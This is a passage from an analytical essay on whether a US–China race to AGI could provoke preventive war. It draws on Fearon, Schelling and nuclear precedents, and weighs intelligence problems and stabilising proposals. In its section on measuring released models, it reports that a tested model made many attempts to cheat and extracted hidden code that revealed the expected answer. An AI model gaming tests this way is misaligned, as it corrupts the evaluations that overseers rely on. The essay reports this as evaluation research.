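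Preventive wars are harder to count than preemptive ones. Betts noted that they look common if one believes the people who start wars, who nearly always claim to be acting in self-defence. To avoid relying on these claims, Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used databases that classify states as content with the existing order or eager to change it. He assumed that a contented state which attacked a discontented one was acting preemptively or preventively. His best estimate was that 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or about 23, were of either type. His data could not separate the two, but if Reiter's count of only three preemptive wars is right, most of the 23 must have been preventive.

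Lindley infers a state's motive from whether it is labelled contented or discontented, but a contented state may attack for reasons other than fear. One of his findings nevertheless fits Fearon's account well. States that attacked preemptively or preventively had on average less than half the power of the states they attacked, which Lindley read as a sign of desperation. Discontented attackers, by contrast, were usually at least twice as strong as their victims.

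*The Preemptive Paradox*, a dissertation on the rise of great powers, argues that established powers rarely attack rising ones, because a rising power poses little immediate threat and governments worry more about rivals that can already hurt them. This is less reassuring about the United States and China, since each is already the other's most capable rival.

### Which problem an AI race resembles

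A state that falls behind in a race to AGI is in a position more like Germany's in 1914 than Israel's in 1967. The danger comes from what its rival could demand or take in a few years, rather than from an imminent attack, and it would exist even if the rival's present leaders sincerely promised restraint. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to this situation and argues that the inability to make binding promises creates a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence. The post calls this war preemptive, but it is preventive in the sense used here.

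RAND's study lists two things a government should consider before it strikes: how certain it is that the enemy will attack, and how much better off it would be by going first. A government that has fallen behind in AI might think a later attack quite unlikely and still want to stop its rival, because it fears losing influence, markets and allies without a fight, which nuclear threats do little to prevent.

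Whether Fearon's condition holds depends on how suddenly AI advances, which writers on AI disagree about. If superintelligence arrives in a sudden leap, as Katzke and Futerman assumed for the sake of argument, *p*2 is far above *p*1 and the leader can offer almost nothing to make up for the difference. If progress comes in thousands of small steps, as Mazarr expects, the leader can make concessions along the way, but only if the two governments can agree on each concession and carry it out quickly enough. If they need two years to negotiate one, two years of steady progress may have the same effect as a single jump.

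Nuclear weapons affect the other side of the condition by raising the damage a war would do. In the example above, B's share under peace can never fall below zero, and accepting A's terms gives it up to 1 in the first period. B will therefore not attack, however great the shift in power, if a war would do it damage worth 4 or more (40 per cent of everything in dispute). A nuclear war over trade or influence would do far more damage than that. This protection disappears if B's leaders think that what they stand to lose is worth as much as their cities, because even a nuclear war could then seem small compared with what is in dispute.

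In Fearon's theory, the leader's one remedy is to limit its new strength or give some of it away. In the 18th and 19th centuries, powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to make them less tempted to attack. The concession has to come before the shift in power, and the leader must not be able to take it back. Aschenbrenner's plan gets this order wrong, because the United States would make China an offer once it was clearly going to win, when China would have only an American promise to rely on.

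A concession that strengthens the other side creates a similar problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Chips and data centres are also sources of power, so a government asked to give some up would worry that the other side would use them to demand more. But Fearon found that this kind of war happens only if even the smallest possible concession would cause a large jump in the other side's power, and computing power is easy to divide into small amounts.

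The discussion so far concerns real shifts in power, but governments act on what they believe. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, lead author of RAND's 2006 study, argued that fear of a rival's AI breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack even if the breakthrough was imaginary. Rendall and colleagues likewise argued that in a crisis, unfounded fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack.

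### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have attacked, or considered attacking, a rival's most feared technology several times since 1945, nearly always a nuclear programme. These cases are the closest precedents for an attack on an AI project.

The United States considered such an attack on China in 1963 and 1964, before China had the bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* reconstructs the deliberations from declassified papers. American officials feared that a bomb would embolden Mao and intimidate his neighbours. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. China could not have answered an attack with nuclear weapons, though it could have retaliated against Taiwan or American forces in Asia. A State Department study concluded that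 a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and the Americans could not be sure they had found all the plants. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Nixon visited Beijing within eight years, and Betts thought the reconciliation showed that waiting had been wise.

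In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, was already fighting Iran, and did not retaliate. Many people regard the raid as a success, but Betts was doubtful, because a reactor is of little use for bombs without a plant to extract the plutonium, and it is not clear that Iraq was close to having one. Within a decade Iraq had learned to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. Betts found it hard to say whether the raid had slowed the Iraqi programme or spurred it on.

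Iran was much better able to hit back. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Both governments feared that Iran, which had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, could soon enrich it further and build a bomb. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and, after giving warning, fired a smaller salvo at an American base in Qatar. The bombing severely damaged the plants, but American estimates of how long it had set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a larger scale.

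Governments have been more cautious when the target already had nuclear weapons. In the early 1950s a US Navy secretary, a senator and an Air Force general called for an attack on the Soviet Union, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Officials studied the idea early in the Eisenhower administration but did not pursue it far. Betts observed that many in the West saw Stalin as another Hitler, and that Stalin was dead within a few years.

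The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China in 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought in March over an island in the Ussuri river, and Moscow feared a hostile neighbour with a growing arsenal. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. By then China had a few nuclear weapons, some missiles that could reach Soviet territory, and an enormous army. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet threat was a bluff. The threat brought China into negotiations, but it also helped push China towards the United States.

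China's reaction that autumn was close to what Schelling had feared. Its leaders suspected that the Soviet delegation's arrival for talks in October might be cover for a surprise attack. They left Beijing and put their forces on high alert, but they did not strike first. China could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, so it had much less to gain from a first strike than a stronger nuclear power would have had. The episode is therefore better evidence of restraint among weak nuclear states than among states that think they could win.

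| Target | Had nuclear weapons? | What the target could do in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | No | Attack Taiwan or American forces in Asia | No attack; China tested a bomb |
| Iraq, 1981 | No | Very little | Reactor destroyed; effect on the programme disputed |
| Iran, from June 2025 | No | Fire missiles at Israel and American bases | Plants badly damaged; new attack in February 2026 |
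| Soviet Union, early 1950s | Yes | Nuclear and conventional war | No attack |
| China, 1969 | Yes | Limited nuclear reply, long land war | Threat only; talks began |

States have bombed the nuclear programmes only of countries without nuclear weapons, though the cases are few. But having nuclear weapons does not prevent every attack. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has none, used drones to destroy Russian bombers that can carry them. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so it had less to fear from provoking Russia than a country at peace would have.

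### What a delay is worth

Fearon's model assumes that a war settles a dispute permanently. The raids on Iraq and Iran at best delayed their nuclear programmes, and a preventive attack is less attractive if its effect is only temporary. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning is about to rise to 70 per cent. Suppose that each period lasts a year and that an attack by B is certain to work but only postpones the shift in power. The two sides share everything in dispute equally until the shift, and B gets only a tenth of it afterwards. An attack that costs B 2 would have to delay the shift by about eight years to be better than accepting it. American estimates of the delay in Iran were about two years at most, and Betts could not tell whether the raid on Osirak had caused any delay.

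A delay may be worth more in an AI race than it was to Israel, which was not trying to catch up with Iraq. China could use a six-month interruption of American research to overtake the United States, in which case the shift in power would never come. Covert sabotage might also require less of the attacker than bombing. On the other hand, a developer can probably recover its earlier work faster than Iran can rebuild its centrifuges. The attacker would have to repeat the operation each time its rival recovered, and would be more likely to be caught each time.

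By these standards, an attack on a nuclear power's AI projects is unlikely while its rival thinks it can keep up. The risk rises if the rival becomes convinced that a large shift in power is close, that an attack would delay it long enough to matter, and that the victim would limit its response. The history of nuclear programmes gives little guidance, because no government has yet believed all three about a nuclear-armed rival.

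### Data centres as targets

Data centres have already been attacked. In early March 2026 Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Iran was then at war with the United States and Israel and was firing at targets across the Gulf. The Iranian news agency Fars linked the Bahrain strike to such centres' support for the enemy's military and intelligence work.

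This was retaliation in a war that had already begun. It was directed at buildings that serve banks and ordinary businesses, and it had no evident connection with anyone's progress towards AGI. But it suggests that a state with cheap drones can reach large data centres within range of its territory. The biggest American and Chinese data centres are deep inside nuclear-armed countries, so an attacker would need longer-range weapons or agents inside the country, and would have to expect far more dangerous retaliation.

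## Whether each side can tell how close the other is

A government will fear a large shift in power only if it believes one is coming, and that depends on what it can find out about its rival's AI. It may miss a breakthrough until it is too late to respond, or it may wrongly conclude that one has happened and race or attack needlessly. A government that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer breakthroughs but respond to more false alarms, the same trade-off that Schelling's radar operator faced.

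The radar operator soon learns whether he was right, but an intelligence agency that warns of a breakthrough may wait years to find out, because a rival hiding one looks much like a rival with nothing to hide. A false alarm can also do harm without starting a war. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that the bomb's builders had taken too little care, largely because they misjudged German and Soviet progress. The paper also says that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI.

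A dash is a secret attempt to reach superintelligence first. How much a sign should worry a government depends on how much more often the sign appears when a rival is making a dash than when it is not. The table uses invented figures for a government that initially puts the chance of a dash at 5 per cent.

| What the government sees | How often it would see this during a dash | How often it would see this otherwise | Chance of a dash, given this sign |
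|---|---|---|---|
| A huge new data centre | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| A leading company stops releasing its best models | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| A well-placed spy reports a dash | 50% | 1% | 72% |

The data centre is almost useless as a warning because any large AI company would build one. The spy's report is alarming, but if the spy reports nothing, the chance that the other side is close falls only from 5 to about 3 per cent, so each side can find reasons for fear more easily than for reassurance.

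### Data centres, chips and people

Large projects are hard to hide, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman gave. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that an American intelligence unit could also track chip smuggling and keep lists of the most important Chinese laboratories and researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. An agency might be able to track a good share of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares this to how agencies have searched for secret weapons programmes, starting with the people and organisations most likely to be involved. A few researchers trying a new approach on ordinary computers might still escape notice.

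A rival can use all this to estimate how much AI a country can train and run, but it can't tell what the computers are doing. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) considered what would happen once AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. The computers that one leading company already has could then do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The company could switch those computers from serving customers to doing research, and the data centers would look the same from a satellite.

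Chan and colleagues also point out that a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Software progress, which is the hardest kind to see, could therefore also accelerate most suddenly.

Whether AI progress would accelerate depends on what Chan and colleagues call *r*, the returns to research effort, which resembles the multiplier in Schelling's account of fear. Once AI does all the research, each improvement produces better AI researchers but makes the next improvement harder to find. Progress speeds up for as long as *r* stays above 1, and fades if *r* is below 1 because the growing difficulty outweighs the gains in research ability. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, if nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about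 a year and a half of full automation.

They stress that these estimates are very uncertain, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the acceleration. Better estimates require data on how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Companies do not generally publish these figures, so a foreign government would have to steal them, and even then it might not be able to interpret them.

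### Measuring released models

A rival can test any model that a company sells to the public, but even specialists find the results hard to interpret. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it.

In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In March, METR (2026) had estimated that allowing for uncertainty about how long its tasks take people could cut the best models' time horizons by about 30 per cent, though the cut could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers scored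 the model's many attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

On 20 November, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks, so the May warning is now partly out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still described the models as getting harder to measure. Citing figures from the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

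OpenAI had launched Astra eleven weeks earlier. At that rate of doubling, the best models' time horizon would grow by about 60 per cent in eleven weeks, so even a good measurement may be well out of date by the time it is published. METR also warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, since it lacks the staff to test them all.

The results on the new tasks were also a reason not to panic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They do best at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so a rival that looked only at those subjects would overestimate how close the models were to running a research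 programme.

Scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly an assessment can go out of date. The test measures how efficiently a system learns to act in unfamiliar environments. The leading models scored under 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the puzzles. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another version of the software, which rival developers cannot use.

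A foreign agency that tested Astra with its own software might get a score closer to the lower figure and underestimate what OpenAI could do with the model. It could also read too much into the higher figure. The foundation's organisers said that closed puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world, and that a perfect score does not prove a system is AGI.

Comparing released models gives a rough idea of how far one group is behind another. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. This suggests how soon a new ability will spread, but it compares open models with closed ones, not one country with another. It also leaves out models that companies have not released, so if a company has kept a better model to itself for three months, the true lag is closer to seven months.

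A lag in months is also misleading if progress speeds up. Four months at twice the old pace brings as much progress as eight months used to, and four months at ten times the pace brings more than three years' worth. A country could therefore stay four months behind and still be in much greater danger.

### What the companies keep to themselves

OpenAI dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. A rival can infer that a newer model exists, but not how much better it is. The rival also can't be sure why OpenAI withheld it. A cautious company would withhold a dangerous model, but a company hiding its lead could do the same and give the same explanation.

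Models that a company has never announced are a bigger problem. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to the company's private data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models, whose training had finished between July and October 2026. When METR included internal models, Anthropic's benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

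Outsiders could easily have missed this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, so an analyst who counted Anthropic's chips would have missed the change too.

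Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its research that its Claude models lead, with people supervising only at a high level. The share rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A rival can tell from this that automation is increasing quickly, but not how much faster research is going. Even if that 26 per cent took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. METR found a larger effect, mainly because researchers also use AI as an assistant in the rest of their work. The index depends on Anthropic's own definitions, and the company said it used its own models to make the ratings.

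Well-placed insiders can also be misleading. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the company's measured progress had about doubled. A spy who passed on the employees' estimate would have caused unnecessary alarm.

Little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached the public. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. If people with full access are unsure what is happening in their own company, a foreign agency with a few stolen documents is unlikely to find out.

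Anthropic may even have failed to notice its models crossing the early-warning threshold it had set for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference between 1.9 and 2 is trivial in itself, but a government whose policy was to act at 2 would have had to decide whether its rival had reached that point.

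Other evidence suggests that the alarm is premature. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research. He found that the tasks AI could handle in real work were much shorter than the forecasts implied, and that the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October. He used little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, so his findings do not contradict METR's. An analyst in Beijing or Washington could reasonably cite METR to argue for urgency or Naam to argue for patience.

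Secret programmes are harder to assess than secret models at a known company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists hacking, spies, leaks and whistleblowers as possible ways to learn about them. If the Chinese government ran a separate programme in secret, an American agency could learn nothing about it from China's published models, and American analysts would have no equivalent of METR's report to debate.

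### Kreps's case for a faster and more open race

Kreps was responding to this ignorance when she suggested that a faster and more open race might be safer. In *Racing Toward Clarity*, her essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she called the period before AGI the "pre-AGI zone". Governments in this zone know that a powerful technology is coming but cannot tell how far rivals have progressed, what they intend, or what would provoke them. They assume the worst and may decide to strike before they fall behind. Kreps compared this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

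She also thought that AGI, once it existed, could make crises less dangerous. Governments could use it to forecast the effects of sanctions or a blockade, and to see how a rival might interpret a military move. Countries would keep their own systems but test them in similar ways. If their forecasts roughly agreed, they would be less likely to misread each other. This might help governments that misunderstood each other's signals, but it would help less if one of them was hiding an AI programme, because a system's forecasts can't reflect facts nobody has given it.

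Brundage argued in the same volume that the sheer pace of change would itself make international crises likely. Speed also shortens the time a government has to correct a mistaken estimate of its rival, and a simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a government receives one intelligence report a month, and that a report is three times as likely to be alarming if the rival is making a dash as if it isn't. Starting from a 5 per cent chance of a dash, two alarming reports in a row raise it to 32 per cent, four to 81 per cent and six to 97 per cent. (This assumes that the reports are independent. If they all come from the same source, the later ones add much less.)

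If the dash would take 12 months and the government needs six to respond, the government can wait for six reports and be nearly certain. If the dash would take only eight months, the government has to decide after two reports. It must either act on evidence that will be wrong about two times in three, or wait and risk being too late.

Openness can make up for some of this. If better information made an alarming report ten times as likely during a dash as otherwise, two reports would raise the chance of a dash to 84 per cent. In this example, all the benefit comes from openness, and speed only does harm. Kreps compared a fast and open race with a slow and secret one, but a slow and open race might be safer than either. Her best reply would be that a slow race allows more years for a crisis to occur. That is a real drawback, though it shrinks if openness makes each year less dangerous.

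Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If so, ending the dangerous period ten years early would be very valuable. But Chan and colleagues cite tentative projections that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects that last months. If AGI is that close, the dangerous period will be short anyway, and going faster would mostly use up the time left to prepare.

Kreps also assumed that governments could see enough to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results or the amount of computing power a rival was using. At present, they can't. She acknowledged that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. Companies have a similar reason to keep quiet. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic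 co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of research. He still defended the company's redactions on the grounds that explaining what was driving the speed-up would show others how to go faster, a reason that a government could also reasonably give.

Finally, the end of the ambiguous period may not be obvious. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the first AGI, while independent researchers questioned whether its test scores showed general intelligence. If people disagree about whether AGI has arrived, its arrival will not give two suspicious governments the shared understanding that Kreps hoped for.

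### What Washington and Beijing expect

The American government describes AI as a race that somebody will win. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Officials in the previous administration seem to have thought much the same but said so less openly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes American journalists' account of their private conversations with President Biden's senior officials. The officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but they kept returning to China, and they weighed every risk with a view to keeping China from getting ahead.

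None of this shows that American officials expect a single decisive moment. "Winning" could mean reaching superintelligence first, or having the better technology year after year. The proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project is closest to the first meaning, but it came from a commission that advises Congress. Mazarr thinks American officials assume they will stay ahead. If he is right, they have little reason to fear that the next Chinese model will be decisive.

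Mazarr thinks most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the best model. These experts also see long-term advantages in open models, even less powerful ones, because other countries may come to rely on them. A government that thought this way would not regard a lag of a few months as a defeat. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, but they cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

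On this evidence, neither government thinks there will be a point after which it has lost the race, which makes an attack out of fear less likely for now. But the evidence about China comes only from second-hand accounts and public statements. If Biden's officials were much blunter about China in private than in public, Chinese officials may be just as guarded in what they say publicly about the United States.

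Each government also has to interpret what the other country's companies do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the argument that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. The Chinese government may not see it that way. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for the whole industry to slow down, and President Trump disagreed. In November METR reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier. A Chinese analyst could conclude that American companies were struggling to restrain themselves, or that the call to slow down had never been sincere.

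## What would make the race stable

Schelling thought two enemies could make war less likely without trusting each other, because both lose if the advantage of striking first pushes them into war. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a 1960 essay later reprinted in *Daedalus*, he even suspected that they would have to admit their distrust before they could reach any real understanding. Ancient despots who hated one another exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass, and exchanged spies on purpose so that each could get reliable news of the other.

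### Schelling's remedies

If a crisis is dangerous because each side fears for its means of retaliation, then each side should want both sides' means to be safe. Schelling applied this reasoning to submarines in chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argued that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines in case the Soviet Union found one first, but that Americans should hope the search would fail. They also shouldn't want to be the only country with undetectable submarines, because a Soviet government that feared for its missiles might fire them in a crisis.

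A country can protect its forces by getting warning of an attack or by building forces that can survive one without warning. Schelling pointed out in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that the two compete for money and lead to different behaviour. A force that can react within fifteen minutes may deter an attack, but whenever the alarm sounds, its owner has to risk either starting a war by mistake or losing the force on the ground. If the force can survive an attack, its owner can wait for better evidence, and the enemy, knowing this, can wait too. Schelling gave the example of keeping some bombers in the air at all times, which might cause more accidents but still make accidental war less likely, because nobody would have to decide in a hurry what an accident meant.

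The same reasoning led Schelling to a strange result about arms limits. Suppose the United States needs 100 missiles left after an attack to retaliate adequately, and each Soviet missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The Soviet Union fires all its missiles together, so it can't check which targets have survived before firing more. If the United States has 800 missiles, firing one Soviet missile at each leaves about 400, firing two leaves about 200, and firing three leaves about 100. The table repeats the calculation for other limits. The last column follows from Schelling's figures if both sides have the same limit.

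| Limit on each side | American missiles the attack must destroy | Soviet missiles needed | Missiles the Soviet Union would have to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 200 | Hardly any |
| 400 | 300 | 800 | 400 |
| 800 | 700 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

If an agreement limited each side to 200 missiles, the Soviet Union could disarm the United States with about as many as it was allowed, but if the limit were 800, it would have to build and conceal twice as many as it was allowed. The higher limit is therefore more stable, and neither side needs to panic if it falls a little behind.

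Schelling warned that this was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races. The result depends heavily on each missile having an even chance of hitting its target. If the chance were 90 per cent, 800 missiles would leave only about 80 of the other side's 800, and the higher limit would protect neither side. An attacker who could see the results of each salvo before firing the next would need about 1,400 missiles instead of 2,400.

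The arithmetic supports Aschenbrenner's view that abolishing a capability is riskier than reducing it, but it doesn't justify letting both countries have as many AI chips as they like. Extra missiles make a side safer because the enemy has to destroy them, whereas extra chips do little to protect a side from its rival's AI and let a side that breaks an agreement finish its dash sooner. A country should want plenty of whatever would let it survive coming second, such as missiles that AI can't find and networks that AI can't easily break into.

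Schelling also wanted each side to build forces that could wait out a crisis but were poorly suited to starting a war, and to let the other side see this. That did not always require a treaty. When he wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement, and each had reason to think the other would resume if it did. Schelling thought such informal limits had to be simple, because two governments can both recognise a complete halt to testing but are unlikely to guess the same maximum bomb size.

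Each side can also help the other avoid false alarms. Schelling distinguished inspections that catch the guilty from those that let a government prove its innocence. In a crisis, a government that is not about to attack will badly want to convince its enemy of that, and may accept observers it would never tolerate in ordinary times. But there will be no time to recruit and train them, so he suggested giving any inspection system more staff and equipment than its ordinary work required.

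Openness helps only up to a point. Hurricane winds once grounded a very large part of the American bomber force, and Schelling thought it better for both sides not to know too much about each other's occasional weaknesses. Technical change can also make a helpful measure harmful. A satellite that gives both sides warning this year may help an attacker find targets next year, and an agreement about AI would probably become outdated even faster.

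### What each AI proposal changes

The main proposals for stabilising the AI race work on different quantities in Schelling's models. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which peace is worth 1, racing alone 0.5, a mutual race 0 and coming second −4.5. With those payoffs, a side can tolerate only a 10 per cent chance that its rival is racing. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Quantity | Measures that change it | Effect in the example |
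|---|---|---|
| Suspicion that the rival is racing | Counting chips, marking military AI, visible restraint | An inspection that finds nothing lowers suspicion from 15% to about 4% |
| Gain from racing alone | Sharing the benefits, joint development | Cutting the value of racing alone from 0.5 to 0 raises the tolerable suspicion to 18% |
| Loss from coming second | Resilience, defences against AI weapons | Cutting the loss from 4.5 to 2 raises the tolerable suspicion to 20% |
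| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Hardening lowers it; MAIM needs it to stay high | Cutting it from 50% to 10% lowers the tolerable suspicion from 30% to 12% |
| Errors of warning | Incident channels, tracing of cyberattacks, standby inspectors | Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% lowers the yearly chance of a mistaken attack from about 18% to 2% |

(The inspection in the example catches 80 per cent of dashes and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest programmes.)

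Suspicion and errors of warning concern what a government believes, while the other three factors concern what would happen to it. A government that greatly fears coming second may race even after a good inspection, because no inspection can remove all its suspicion. Better information therefore helps most when combined with something that makes second place less frightening.

### Protection, threats and reassurance

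In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller described three strategies a country could use to prevent an attack on its AI development. He called them "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

A country that protects its data centres, chip factories and researchers makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. It can shoot down missiles, hide or reinforce its facilities, or keep spare capacity elsewhere. These defences don't depend on the enemy believing a threat, but the country has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker will look for any remaining weak point.

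Mueller added that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if they lose something by trying. A missile raid is expensive, but a cyberattack may be cheap enough to try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will work is about 87 per cent. A country could also protect itself by destroying the enemy's means of attack first, but this might start the war it was trying to avoid.

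Threats of retaliation cost less, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. They are also fairly credible against a large missile attack. But a nuclear threat would probably not deter a small act of sabotage, especially if the attacker expected to remain anonymous. Retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a country that is losing the race, because it may be glad to sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy its rival's better one. Mueller compared this to trading a rook for a queen.

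Reassurance addresses the desperation that can make even a bad war look better than peace, as it did to Japan's leaders in 1941. The United States could let its companies work with Chinese ones, be more open about its plans, or deliberately leave its AI facilities exposed to attack. Exposure would be hard to arrange because there are many facilities and private companies own most of them. Reputations change slowly, and foreign governments pay more attention to what a country does than to what it promises. Racing hard would make reassurance harder, but Mueller doubted that restraint alone would change China's view of the United States much.

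He favoured measures that serve one strategy without undermining the others. Spare computing capacity threatens nobody, and the ability to trace a cyberattack helps both protection and retaliation. He also advised the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military value if its rival is nervous. A government would lose nothing by this restraint, but AI companies influence public expectations more than governments do, and grand claims help them attract investors.

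### Living with a rival's lead

Mazarr called his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also learn as much as it could about China's progress, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. Mazarr considers this preparation the most important part. It covers power grids and other vital services, cybersecurity, public training and plans for carrying on when systems are damaged. He wants a potential attacker to expect the United States to survive and retaliate, which is close to Schelling's remedy.

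The plan depends on AI progressing gradually, as Mazarr expects, because a country that stayed close to its rival would then never have to choose between acting and losing. He thinks the more immediate dangers will be separate incidents, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen or an AI escaping control, which neither country could remedy by bombing the other's data centres. He concedes that promises alone would not remove suspicion. A sudden leap in progress would make a promise not to attack both more important and harder to believe.

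Two parts of the plan also conflict if both countries adopt it. Mazarr suggests concealing and dispersing American AI facilities and learning as much as possible about Chinese ones. If China concealed and dispersed its facilities too, each government would find it harder to tell how close the other was to AGI.

Frelinger and Mueller, who published RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy in April 2026, also accept that a country may not win the race. In Cold War usage, to "ride out" an attack meant to absorb it before retaliating. Their strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than win it or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve.

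In Schelling's terms, the Rideout strategy reduces the loss from coming second. It assumes that the counters will be ready in time, which is uncertain because systems such as a new class of submarine take a long time to develop. A counter can also look like preparation for an attack, as missile defences do to a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence. The strategy does not address the other danger of haste, that someone may build an AI nobody can control.

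### Hardening and the threat of sabotage

Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. Mueller made the general point that a country cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

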